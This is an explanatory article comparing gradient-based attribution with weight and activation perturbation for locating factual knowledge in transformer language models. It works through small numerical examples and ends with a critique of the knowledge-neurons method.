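# Gradient-based localisation of knowledge in language models compared with weight-dimension perturbation

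## What would it mean to find the weights behind a fact?

Knowledge localisation is the search for the part of a trained language model responsible for a particular piece of information. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a fragment of one) by doing arithmetic on a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model assigns a high probability to "Paris". The model learned this in training, which adjusted all the weights over a large amount of text until predictions like this one came out right, so whatever connects France with Paris must be somewhere in the weights. Researchers who want to correct the fact, erase it or explain how the model produces it would like to know which weights are responsible.

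Researchers look for the weights behind a fact in two main ways. Gradient methods score every weight at once, using the same calculus that trains the model. Perturbation methods change weights directly and measure what stops working. Some perturbation experiments change randomly chosen weights, while others change every weight attached to one coordinate of the model's internal state. The second procedure has no settled name, and "weight-dimension perturbation" is simply a description of it. Comparing gradient and perturbation methods requires some vocabulary and a decision about what "the fact is located here" means, because researchers use that sentence to make at least three different claims.

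### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token of the prompt, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

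$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}_k + \text{feed-forward}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting list and $h_L$ is its hidden state after $L$ layers. The model multiplies the last token's $h_L$ by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities.

Attention moves information between positions. The model predicts "Paris" from the hidden state at "is", which starts out with no information about France, so attention has to bring information from earlier in the prompt. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a first matrix to get a longer list of intermediate numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (in the original design, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the hidden state's length. Each intermediate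 number belongs to one neuron. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), which makes them an obvious place to look for facts.

A model's weights stay fixed after training and are the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the model computes using those weights for a particular prompt, such as hidden states and the neurons' intermediate numbers.

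The table below shows a feed-forward layer small enough to work through by hand, with four neurons, a hidden state of three numbers and invented weights.

| | Input, dim. 1 | Input, dim. 2 | Input, dim. 3 | Output, dim. 1 | Output, dim. 2 | Output, dim. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Neuron C | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
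| Neuron D | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A neuron is a row containing its input weights from the first matrix, followed by its output weights from the second. A weight dimension is a pair of columns, so dimension 2 consists of the second input column and the second output column. Layouts vary between papers. For example, *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) transposes the second matrix, so a neuron's output weights form a column there, but the same weights still belong to each neuron and dimension.

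Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2, 1). Neuron A's activation is 1×1 + 0×2 + 2×1 = 3, and the four activations are 3, 1, 0 and 2 (neuron C's sum is negative, so it becomes zero). Each neuron contributes its output weights multiplied by its activation. The contributions total (−1, 9, 3), so the new hidden state is (0, 11, 4). Switching off neuron A lowers the second number from 11 to 2. Zeroing dimension 2 instead reduces the activations of neurons B and D to zero, because both depended on the second number of the input, and the layer no longer adds anything to that coordinate.

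In real models the two units differ enormously in size. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a 16-layer model with 1,024 hidden dimensions and 4,096 neurons per layer. One of its neurons has 2,048 weights. A weight dimension runs through the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward ones, and through every layer; from the parameter counts in the paper it works out at 12,288 weights in a single layer and nearly 197,000 in all sixteen. Disturbing a whole dimension is therefore a much blunter act than disturbing a neuron. (Newer models complicate the bookkeeping a little. Llama 3, for example, has gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron has a second row of input weights.)

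### The memory hypothesis

The search for a fact's weights looked feasible largely because of how Geva and colleagues read the feed-forward layer. Leaving out a constant term, they write its output as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The vector $k_i$, called the key, holds neuron $i$'s input weights, and the vector $v_i$, called the value, holds its output weights. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The better the hidden state matches a key, the more of the corresponding value goes into the output. This formula is almost the same as that of the older neural memory, which compares a query with stored keys and returns a weighted average of the stored values. The only difference is that the feed-forward layer lacks the step that makes the averaging coefficients add up to one.

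If that is how the layer works, a single neuron could store a fact. Its key would match text about the capital of France, and its value would raise the score of "Paris". Someone who found that neuron could delete it or overwrite its value.

The experiments gave this picture limited support. For 160 keys, ten from each layer, Geva and colleagues collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Some patterns were shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Others were about meaning, such as references to television shows or ranges of time, and these dominated from layer 10 upwards.

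Values fared less well. The researchers multiplied each value by the model's output matrix, which turns it into a ranking of possible next tokens, and checked whether the top token matched the word that had followed the key's strongest trigger in the training text. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. In the upper layers agreement rose to 3.5 per cent. That is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004 per cent, and it still leaves the great majority of neurons without a matching key and value in this sense. (The test also assumes, naively by the paper's own account, that all layers encode tokens in the same way as the last one, which may be unfair to the lower layers.)

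These findings are not about facts, either. A key that responds to television shows does not record who starred in one. The layer's output also combines many neurons. A typical input activates between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons, and in at least roughly 68 per cent of cases the layer's top token is not the top token of any single neuron in it. Where a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of", unlike "Paris", in 60 per cent of cases. The paper established a structure in which a neuron for the capital of France could exist, but later work had to find out whether one does.

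The same formula can also be read per layer. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the per-neuron view from a per-layer view, in which the key is the entire list of activations and the whole second matrix converts it into a value. One layer could well link France to Paris in this way while no neuron in it did so alone, and ranking neurons one by one would then be a search for the wrong kind of object. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the memory account as "one interpretation" of the layer, which seems about right. Some researchers now describe recall as spread out and redundant, as in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026).

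### Gradients, ablations and random controls

A forward pass computes a prediction from a prompt. A backward pass starts from one number, usually the loss, and works back to the weights. For this fact, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "Paris", so it is small when the model gets the answer right. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if any one weight or activation increased slightly and the others stayed fixed.

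In the small layer above, raising neuron A's second output weight from 3 to 3.01 raises the second number of the hidden state by 0.03, because A's activation is 3. The gradient of that number with respect to that weight is therefore 3. The corresponding gradient for neuron C is zero, because C is inactive on this input. One backward pass computes these gradients for all of a model's weights at once, even if there are billions.

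In an ablation, the researcher sets a weight, a neuron or a larger part of the model to zero, runs the forward pass again and compares the probability of "Paris" before and after. Some variants rescale the weights or replace them with random numbers. Each method measures the effect of a change on that prompt, whereas a gradient only predicts it. Barez and colleagues describe one widely used gradient score as a first-order approximation of an intervention, meaning that it extrapolates from the slope at the current values, and zero can be far from those values.

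Neither kind of result means much without a random control, which is the same intervention on an equally large set of weights chosen at random. Suppose that zeroing fifty selected neurons halves the probability of "Paris". If zeroing fifty random neurons from the same layers also halves it, the selection did no better than chance, and the experiment has shown only that losing fifty neurons damages the model. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines, including random activations, as a standing weakness of interpretability research.

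### Three claims in one sentence

Saying that a fact is located somewhere in a model can mean that the fact can be read off there. A researcher takes the hidden state after some layer, multiplies it by the output matrix and checks whether "Paris" ranks near the top, or trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the capital from the activations. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use what a probe can decode, and that a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and count only the accuracy above that level.

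The sentence can also be a causal claim that changing the place changes the answer. A part is necessary if removing it damages the answer, and sufficient if it can produce the answer when everything outside it carries activations from a different, corrupted prompt. Barez and colleagues report that the sets of components researchers identify are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. Negative results are also hard to interpret, because if the model still answers "Paris" after an ablation, the ablated part may be irrelevant, or another part may have supplied the same information.

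It can also mean finding where one can rewrite the fact, so that the model completes the prompt with "Lyon" from then on. But a successful rewrite does not prove that the original fact was stored there, as a demonstration by Benz and colleagues shows. They used ROME, a method that alters one feed-forward matrix, to make the 2019 model GPT2-XL complete "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany". In the unedited model, "South" (for South Africa) became the leading candidate at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" led from layer 24 onwards, so the new answer did not emerge in the way the old one had. Causal tracing, a technique that looks for the activations that matter most to an answer, had pointed to layer 7 as the place to edit. Editing there gave similar results. This is only one prompt from a demonstration of a software tool, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it does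 show that a rewrite can succeed at two layers ten apart.

Gradient scores and perturbations both bear on the causal claim, since a gradient score predicts what a change would do and a perturbation tests it. Neither a large gradient nor a gradient of zero at a neuron settles whether "Paris" is readable from it. The gradient does offer a hint about where the fact could be rewritten, because training uses it to decide how to adjust each weight, and a small adjustment to a weight with a large gradient has a large effect. But many weights may have large gradients, so a large gradient doesn't establish that the fact is located there, and only trying the edit shows whether the new answer holds up when the prompt is worded differently.

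### Precision and specificity

Precision is one of two easily confused measures of success. It is the share of the selected weights that carry the target information. Computing it requires a model in which researchers already know where the information sits, usually because they put it there themselves. But nobody knows where an ordinary model stores the link between France and Paris.

Specificity is the degree to which changing the selected weights affects the target fact and leaves others intact, and anyone can test it. After zeroing the weights, prompt the model for the capital of Italy, for other facts about France, and for some ordinary prose. Benz and colleagues use the word in this sense for knowledge editing, where only the targeted fact should change, and they keep "locality" for the separate requirement that the edit touch only a small subset of the parameters. (Other authors use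 "locality" for what is here called specificity, which does not help.)

Either can be high while the other is low. If only ten of a hundred selected weights carry the fact and the other ninety do little, precision is 10 per cent, yet zeroing all hundred may remove "Paris" and disturb nothing else. If all hundred carry the fact but also serve the capitals of Italy and Spain, precision is 100 per cent, but zeroing them also removes "Rome" and "Madrid". Such collateral damage is a serious risk when the unit is a whole neuron, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It is probably worse for weight dimensions, because the model that Geva and colleagues studied has only 1,024 of them, and every fact, grammatical rule and habit of style in the model has to pass through those.

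## How is a gradient related to a perturbation?

A gradient correctly predicts the result of an ablation if the output changes linearly as the weight goes from its trained value to zero. Otherwise the prediction and the result can differ greatly, and basic calculus gives the size of the difference.

### From removal to a score

A weight's exact importance for a prompt is the loss without it minus the loss with it:

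$$I_j = L(\theta \text{ with } \theta_j = 0) - L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and every weight except $\theta_j$ keeps its trained value. A positive $I_j$ means that removing the weight makes the right answer less likely. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes the absolute value of $I_j$. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) squares it to avoid assuming that removing a neuron always raises the loss, since removing some neurons lowers it. Pruning means shrinking a network by deleting the parts it needs least. Both choices discard the sign, so a weight that makes the right answer less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely.

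Computing $I_j$ exactly for every weight takes a separate altered model for each, which both groups reject as too expensive. They approximate it with a Taylor series, which describes a function near a point by its slope, its curvature and so on:

$$L(\theta_j + \delta) = L(\theta_j) + g_j\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2} h_j\,\delta^2 + \dots$$

The gradient $g_j$ is the slope of the loss, and $h_j$ is the rate at which that slope changes. For a small enough step $\delta$, the squared term is negligible and the predicted change in loss is $g_j\delta$. Halving the step halves the predicted change but cuts the leading error to a quarter, which is why gradients are reliable for small perturbations.

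Removing the weight means taking the step $\delta = -\theta_j$. This gives the form that *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) states for a single weight:

$$I_j \approx -\theta_j g_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_j^2 h_j$$

Dropping the curvature term leaves $-\theta_j g_j$, the weight-times-gradient score, which takes only one backward pass for the whole model. (Zhang and colleagues write the series around zero, which strictly calls for the gradient at zero. The gradient they use is the ordinary one, at the trained value.)

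For the four-neuron layer from the previous section, the score works in some cases and fails in others. The input is still (1, 2, 1) and the output is still (0, 11, 4). The table gives the predicted and actual change in one output number after setting a single weight to zero.

| Weight set to zero | Output number | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, second output weight (3) | Second | −9 | −9 |
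| Neuron B, second input weight (1) | First | −2 | −1 |
| Neuron C, first input weight (−2) | First | 0 | +2 |

The prediction is exact for neuron A because the output is linear in that weight. Neuron B is initially active, but removing the weight takes its sum from 1 to −1, and its activation stops falling at zero. The linear prediction continues below zero, so it is twice the actual change. Neuron C is inactive, so all its weights have a gradient of zero, yet removing its negative input weight switches it on.

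### Adding an amount or changing by a percentage

Ranking weights by gradient alone compares how much the loss changes when the same amount is added to each weight. Multiplying each gradient by its weight compares the effect of the same percentage change instead, and the two rankings can disagree completely. Suppose one weight is 0.001 with a gradient of 50, and another is 2 with a gradient of 0.5. Adding 0.01 to each changes the loss by about 0.5 for the small weight and 0.005 for the large one. Increasing each by 1 per cent changes the loss by about 0.0005 for the small weight and 0.01 for the large one. The percentage ranking is better suited to choosing weights to zero, because zeroing reduces every weight by 100 per cent.

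Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, make this precise. They describe each nonzero weight by the logarithm of its size, $u_j = \log|\theta_j|$. Moving $u_j$ by a small amount changes the weight by a fixed percentage, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = \theta_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

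The product of a weight and its gradient, $\theta_j g_j$, is itself a gradient in logarithmic coordinates. If each weight changes by its own small percentage, and the square root of the sum of the squared percentages is fixed, the loss rises fastest, to first order, when each percentage is proportional to that weight's $\theta_j g_j$.

The product also has a practical advantage in networks with ReLU neurons. Doubling all of neuron A's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the layer's behaviour unchanged. But it doubles the neuron's activation, so the gradient for its second output weight rises from 3 to 6. That weight falls from 3 to 1.5, so the product stays at 9. This rescaling would therefore change a ranking by gradients alone, but not a ranking by the product.

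The theorems hold for sufficiently small percentage changes to the weights, so they do not cover removing a weight entirely. In logarithmic coordinates, removal is an infinitely large change, because $\log|\theta_j|$ goes to minus infinity as the weight goes to zero. Datta and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why masking high-scoring weights damages a model so badly. It may, but only their masking experiments can establish that the damage happens.

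### What curvature adds

Older pruning methods used the curvature term to rank weights and ignored the gradient. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that these methods assume training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is approximately zero. They also assume that removing weights is a small change and that the curvature stays constant over that change.

That reasoning does not apply well to facts. *MoreauPruner* (2024) repeats the observation that pruning a language model usually involves data from outside its training set, on which the gradient is not zero. A single training example can also have a large gradient, because at a minimum of the average loss the gradients of different examples cancel out only when added together. The gradient for "The capital of France is" therefore remains usable even in a thoroughly trained model. However, it can be unstable. The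 same paper points out that small changes to the weights alter simple gradient scores enough to change which weights a pruning method selects.

The complete set of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers who want curvature usually keep only the diagonal, which pairs each weight with itself. Molchanov and colleagues did this for small networks and could not compute the Hessian at all for their larger ones.

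Their measurements suggest that including curvature improves the score modestly. They set each filter of an image classifier (the equivalent of a neuron) to zero in turn, recorded the true effect, and compared the ranking of filters by this effect with their ranking by score. In an 18-layer network, the rank correlation was 0.924 for the first-order score and 0.957 with curvature included, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a 101-layer network trained on a much larger image collection, the correlation was 0.965 for the first-order score and 0.587 for the size of the weights alone. Comparing filters only within the same layer lowered the first-order score's correlation from 0.965 to 0.870, so part of the agreement came from differences between layers.

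These are good results for an approximation that takes so little compute, but they depend heavily on where the gradient is taken. Molchanov and colleagues attached a multiplier, fixed at 1, to each filter and took the gradient with respect to that multiplier. In the 18-layer network, the correlation was 0.924 with the multiplier after a normalisation step, but only 0.295 with it before. This is probably because normalisation returns a filter's output to a standard scale, which largely cancels a small change in the multiplier but cannot restore a signal that has been removed entirely. The experiments also averaged over many images, whereas a search for one fact may have only a handful of prompts.

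The multiplier also avoids double counting when the unit is a whole neuron. Adding up weight times gradient over all of neuron A's weights predicts that removing the neuron will lower the second output number by 18, but the real drop is 9. A neuron's effect is the product of its input side and its output side, so the sum counts the effect once for each side. A multiplier on the neuron's activation counts it only once and gives 9.

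### Saturation

The most serious failure for factual knowledge occurs when a model is already confident. Suppose that a model's probability for "Paris" is $\sigma(w)$, where

$$\sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}$$

and a single weight $w$ supplies the whole lead of "Paris" over its only rival. At $w = 4$ the probability is 0.982. Removing the weight brings it to 0.5, a coin toss, so the exact effect is a drop of 0.482. The slope of the curve at 4 is only 0.0177, and weight times gradient therefore predicts a drop of $4 \times 0.0177 = 0.071$, about a seventh of the truth.

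The gradient is accurate for a small change: lowering $w$ from 4 to 3.9 reduces the probability by 0.00185, and the gradient predicts 0.00177. It underestimates the effect of setting $w$ to zero because the curve is nearly flat at 4 and much steeper on the way to zero. Adding the curvature term raises the predicted drop from 0.071 to 0.207, and adding a third-order term raises it to 0.375, which is still a fifth below the actual drop.

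The error also grows as the model becomes more certain. If $w$ is 8 instead of 4, removing it lowers the probability by 0.500, but the score falls to 0.003. Of two facts stored this way, the more firmly learned one would therefore get the lower score. Switching from the probability to the loss does not help, since the loss is also nearly flat once the probability is close to 1. Taking the gradient of the lead $w$ itself would help, because the lead does not flatten. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) uses a classifier's raw scores instead of its final probabilities for this reason. But a real model has many other nonlinear steps between a weight and the model's raw scores, and any of them can saturate.

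### Integrated gradients

If the trouble is that the slope changes along the way, one remedy is to measure it all along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, do this with integrated gradients. For a function $F$ of several quantities $x_1, \dots, x_n$, they choose a baseline $x'$, often all zeros, and move in a straight line from there to the actual values:

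$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along the line, so the formula uses that average in place of the gradient at the end of the line. In the sigmoid example, the average slope between 0 and 4 is 0.1205, and four times that is 0.482, which equals the effect of removal. In practice, one adds up gradients at a limited number of points. Here, the slopes at just four points, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, add up to 0.483.

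Exact agreement follows from a property called completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. With only one quantity, that difference is the effect of removing it, so integrated gradients gives the same result as an ablation but takes more computation. The method becomes useful with many quantities, because one set of gradients computed along the line scores all of them.

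Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje extended the method to hidden neurons, and other researchers have since used it to look for neurons linked to a fact. The same calculus also applies to a network's weights.

Completeness says less than it may seem to, because it concerns the removal of everything at once. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje point out that the scores of a smaller group need not add up to the effect of ablating that group, and they tested how far off they were. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they switched off the tenth of a layer's neurons that differed most from their baseline activations, then compared the real effect with the sum of the scores. In one layer the average error was 255.5 for integrated gradients and 255.3 for the plain gradient multiplied by the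 difference from the baseline, so all that integration bought nothing. (They warn against generalising, and the raw scores they used had removed one source of saturation in advance.)

The score also depends on the baseline. In the sigmoid example, the weight's score is 0.482 with a baseline of 0, which measures the effect of losing all of the weight, and 0.101 with a baseline of 2, which measures the effect of losing half of it.

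### Redundancy

Saturation makes gradients underestimate what an ablation would reveal. Redundancy can defeat gradients and single ablations together. Suppose that two neurons, with activations $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, can each supply "Paris" alone, and that the output is

$$y = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

With $a = b = 1$, the output is 1. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is zero, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is also zero. Switching off either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. Switching off both reduces the output to 0. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither is involved in the fact, even though each measurement was accurate.

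*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives essentially the same example as an objection to both families of methods. The usual second-order approximation, which adds only the diagonal of the Hessian, doesn't help because the second derivative of each neuron with itself is zero. The off-diagonal entries, which researchers discard to save memory, describe the redundancy between neurons. Here the entry for $a$ and $b$ is −1, and including it predicts the effect of removing both neurons exactly.

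Integrated gradients does detect the two neurons. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both activations equal $\alpha$ and the gradient for each is $1-\alpha$. This gradient averages 0.5 over the line, so each neuron scores 0.5 and the scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

That 0.5 comes from dividing a joint effect between the neurons, and no experiment on one neuron will reproduce it. Ablating $a$ still changes nothing. Other paths divide the effect differently. For example, raising $a$ fully from zero before changing $b$ gives 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$, with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable quantities equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions.

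The choice of attribution method can change the result when two parts are both necessary for an output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two numbers, currently 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, because it remains the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the current values. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from economics, averages over the two orders of switching the numbers on and attributes half to each. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". But setting the second number to zero would also reduce the output to zero, so a part with a score of zero may still be necessary.

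Redundancy also matters in practice. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned their 18-layer network, ranking the filters once and removing them in that order worked much worse than recalculating the ranking after each round. This was true even when they ranked filters by the exact effect of removing each one alone, so approximation error cannot be the whole explanation. Each filter's importance depended on which others remained. The effect may be small if one removes only a few parts. In one layer of a much smaller network, they searched every combination of filters and did little better than by removing the best single candidate at each step.

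### Perturbing every weight at once

Between moving one weight and following a gradient lies another option, which is to nudge all the weights at once in a random direction and record what happens to the loss. Each weight $i$ gets its own random number $u_i$, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a small step in the direction $u$, the change in loss per unit of step is

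$$g \cdot u = \sum_j g_j u_j$$

This is a single number for the entire model, and on its own it cannot say which weights were responsible. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, share it out by multiplying it by the direction again, which gives the estimate $(g \cdot u)\,u$. For weight $i$ this is

$$\hat g_i = g_i u_i^2 + u_i\sum_{j \neq i} g_j u_j$$

The average of $u_i^2$ is 1, and the average of $u_i u_j$ is 0 for two different weights, so the estimate equals $g_i$ on average. Random perturbation therefore estimates the same gradient that backpropagation computes, but without a backward pass.

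The drawback is noise. The first part of $\hat g_i$ has a variance of $2g_i^2$, because the variance of $u_i^2$ is 2. Every other weight adds its own $g_j^2$, for a total of $\|g\|^2 - g_i^2$, where $\|g\|^2$ is the sum of all the squared gradients. The two parts are uncorrelated, so

$$\text{Var}(\hat g_i) = \|g\|^2 + g_i^2$$

Nearly all the noise in the estimate for one weight comes from the others. Averaging over $k$ random directions divides the variance by $k$. To get the typical error down to the size of $g_i$ itself takes

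$$k = \frac{\|g\|^2}{g_i^2} + 1$$

If the gradient is spread evenly over $n$ weights, each $g_i^2$ is $\|g\|^2/n$ and the number of trials is $n + 1$. A model with seven billion weights would need about seven billion trials, and each estimate would still be no larger than its own error. Moving the weights one at a time takes $n$ trials and gives each gradient almost exactly, so random directions save no trials in this case. If a single weight held the whole gradient, about a hundred trials would usually be enough to pick it out of billions. Random perturbation can therefore localise a fact in few trials only if the fact is already well localised.

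The noise from the other weights remains even when the change in loss is measured perfectly. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) finds that, for random directions of fixed length, the total variance is then $(n-1)\|g\|^2$. In experiments that move the weights, the step is finite, so the change in loss depends on curvature as well as slope. *Stochastic Variational Optimization* (2018) shows that this generally biases the average of the estimates. It also shows that in the simplest version, which multiplies the noise by the loss itself, shrinking the step reduces the bias but makes the variance grow without limit. Subtracting the unperturbed loss first prevents that growth but does not remove the noise from the other weights.

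Noisy gradient estimates can be good enough for training. Baydin and colleagues trained several networks with one random direction per update. This works because errors in different directions partly cancel over many steps. Localisation needs more accurate estimates because it uses the individual entries of the gradient. Even in training, the estimate from a single random direction has limits. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) reports that it becomes less accurate and larger in magnitude as the number of parameters rises, so the method takes larger steps in worse directions.

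Perturbing in fewer directions can improve the gradient estimate. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, randomly perturb a layer's activations and measure how well the estimated gradient aligns with the true one, using the squared cosine of the angle between them (1 is perfect alignment). For a layer of $n$ neurons, this averages about $k/(k+n+1)$ after $k$ trials, so it is only about one half even with as many trials as neurons. They then restrict the perturbations to the $d$ directions in which the activations mostly vary, and the average becomes $\alpha k/(k+d+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the squared gradient lying in those directions. When $d$ is far below $n$, the estimate improves much faster with more trials, but it can never recover the part of the gradient outside those directions. In image classifiers, the restricted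 noise led to substantially better learning than unrestricted noise, but on a large image collection it still did worse than backpropagation.

Perturbing a whole weight dimension is another such restriction, with directions fixed by the model's layout instead of its activity. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, this leaves 1,024 dimensions to test instead of about 200 million weights. Disturbing many weights together can also reveal redundancy that does not show up in any gradient. In the example with two interchangeable neurons, halving both activations lowers the output from 1 to 0.75, while halving either one alone leaves it at 1. However, perturbing a whole dimension locates knowledge less precisely, since a drop could come from any of the dimension's weights or from the combined effect of disturbing several.

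## How do gradient methods find neurons tied to a fact?

The best-known gradient search for a fact applies integrated gradients to the neurons of the feed-forward layers and keeps the few that score highest. Dai, Dong and colleagues named these "knowledge neurons" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They worked with BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. Their version had 12 layers of 3,072 such neurons, or 36,864 in total. BERT is tiny by current standards and does not generate text as today's models do, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still apply versions of the procedure to much larger models.

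### From a prompt to four neurons

The search starts with a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin) and a prompt that omits the object, "The capital of Ireland is ___". An ordinary forward pass gives each neuron's activation at the blank. The procedure then sets activations to one twentieth of their normal values, then two twentieths, and so on up to the full values. At each step it computes the gradient of the probability of "Dublin". Neuron $i$ gets the score

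$$s_i = \frac{a_i}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} g_i\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $g_i(k/20)$ is its gradient at step $k$. The sum approximates the integral in integrated gradients, with zero as the baseline. Twenty steps come fairly close. On the sigmoid curve from the previous section, with $w = 4$, they give 0.459, and the exact value is 0.482.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues then kept only the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. This removes neurons that work against "Dublin", because their scores are negative. Some of the remaining neurons may have more to do with the prompt's grammar or wording than with Ireland. To remove those, a second filter uses several paraphrases of the same fact and keeps only the neurons that pass the threshold in more than 70 per cent of them, which means at least seven out of nine. The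 paraphrases came from PARAREL, a collection of prompt templates written by experts. After dropping relations with too few templates, Dai and colleagues had 34 relations, 27,738 facts and about 253,000 prompts.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact in BERT. The method kept neurons that were shared by more than a set percentage of the prompts for a fact. This threshold started at 70 per cent and, for each relation, was raised or lowered in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons was between two and five. Because the threshold was tuned to produce that range, the average is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

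### One neuron at a time or a whole layer

The published formula treats the probability of "Dublin" as a function of one neuron's activation. Taken literally, the formula raises that activation from zero while all the other neurons keep their normal values. Because only one quantity changes, the score would measure the same thing as ablating the neuron, but with more computation. Alternatively, all the neurons in a layer can be scaled together, with every neuron's gradient taken from the same backward passes.

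The reported speed suggests the second reading, in which a whole layer is scaled at once. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts. Scaling one neuron at a time would take 36,864 × 20 × 9, or about 6.6 million, gradient computations. That is half a million per second, which is not credible for the graphics processors they used. Scaling one layer at a time takes 2,160, or about 160 per second. The estimated running time for *knowledge neurons*, an independent open-source replication, is about a day for the whole dataset on one decent processor, which also rules out scaling single neurons there. This evidence is indirect, but the speeds are hard to explain otherwise.

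Scaling neurons separately and scaling a whole layer together can give different results when neurons are redundant. The search misses the two interchangeable neurons from the previous section if it scales them separately, but finds them if they are in the same layer and it scales them together. If they are in different layers and the later one does not depend on the earlier one, scaling one layer at a time also misses them.

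Scoring neurons jointly also makes the scores harder to interpret, because each score is a neuron's share of a joint effect and doesn't predict what happens when that neuron alone is switched off. Suppressing the selected neurons is therefore a real test of the selection. The test would be close to circular if each score did predict the effect of switching off its neuron.

### What happened to the facts

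Dai and colleagues suppressed a fact's knowledge neurons by setting their activations to zero, and amplified them by doubling the activations. Suppression lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and amplification raised it by 31.17 per cent. For comparison, they selected a similar number of neurons by activation alone and filtered them the same way. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability by 1.47 per cent, and amplifying them lowered it by 1.27 per cent.

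The gap is large, but activation is a very weak baseline because it shows that a neuron is active without showing which answer it favours. When neurons were chosen by activation, two facts with different relations shared on average 1.92 of their roughly four neurons, so the method was largely picking neurons that are active whatever the fact. With integrated gradients, such pairs shared only 0.09 neurons, while pairs with the same relation shared 1.23. This suggests that some knowledge neurons are tied to the relation "capital of" in general and not to Ireland.

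A test on web text leaves the same ambiguity. The selected neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of their fact, 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject, and −0.018 on random sentences. For Ireland, the sentences that activated the neurons most described Dublin as the country's "capital and largest city", while a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination had much less effect. A neuron that responds to the phrase "capital and largest city" would behave the same way. Sentences about the capital of Italy would have shown whether the neurons respond to the fact or to the phrase, but neither control group was designed to include them.

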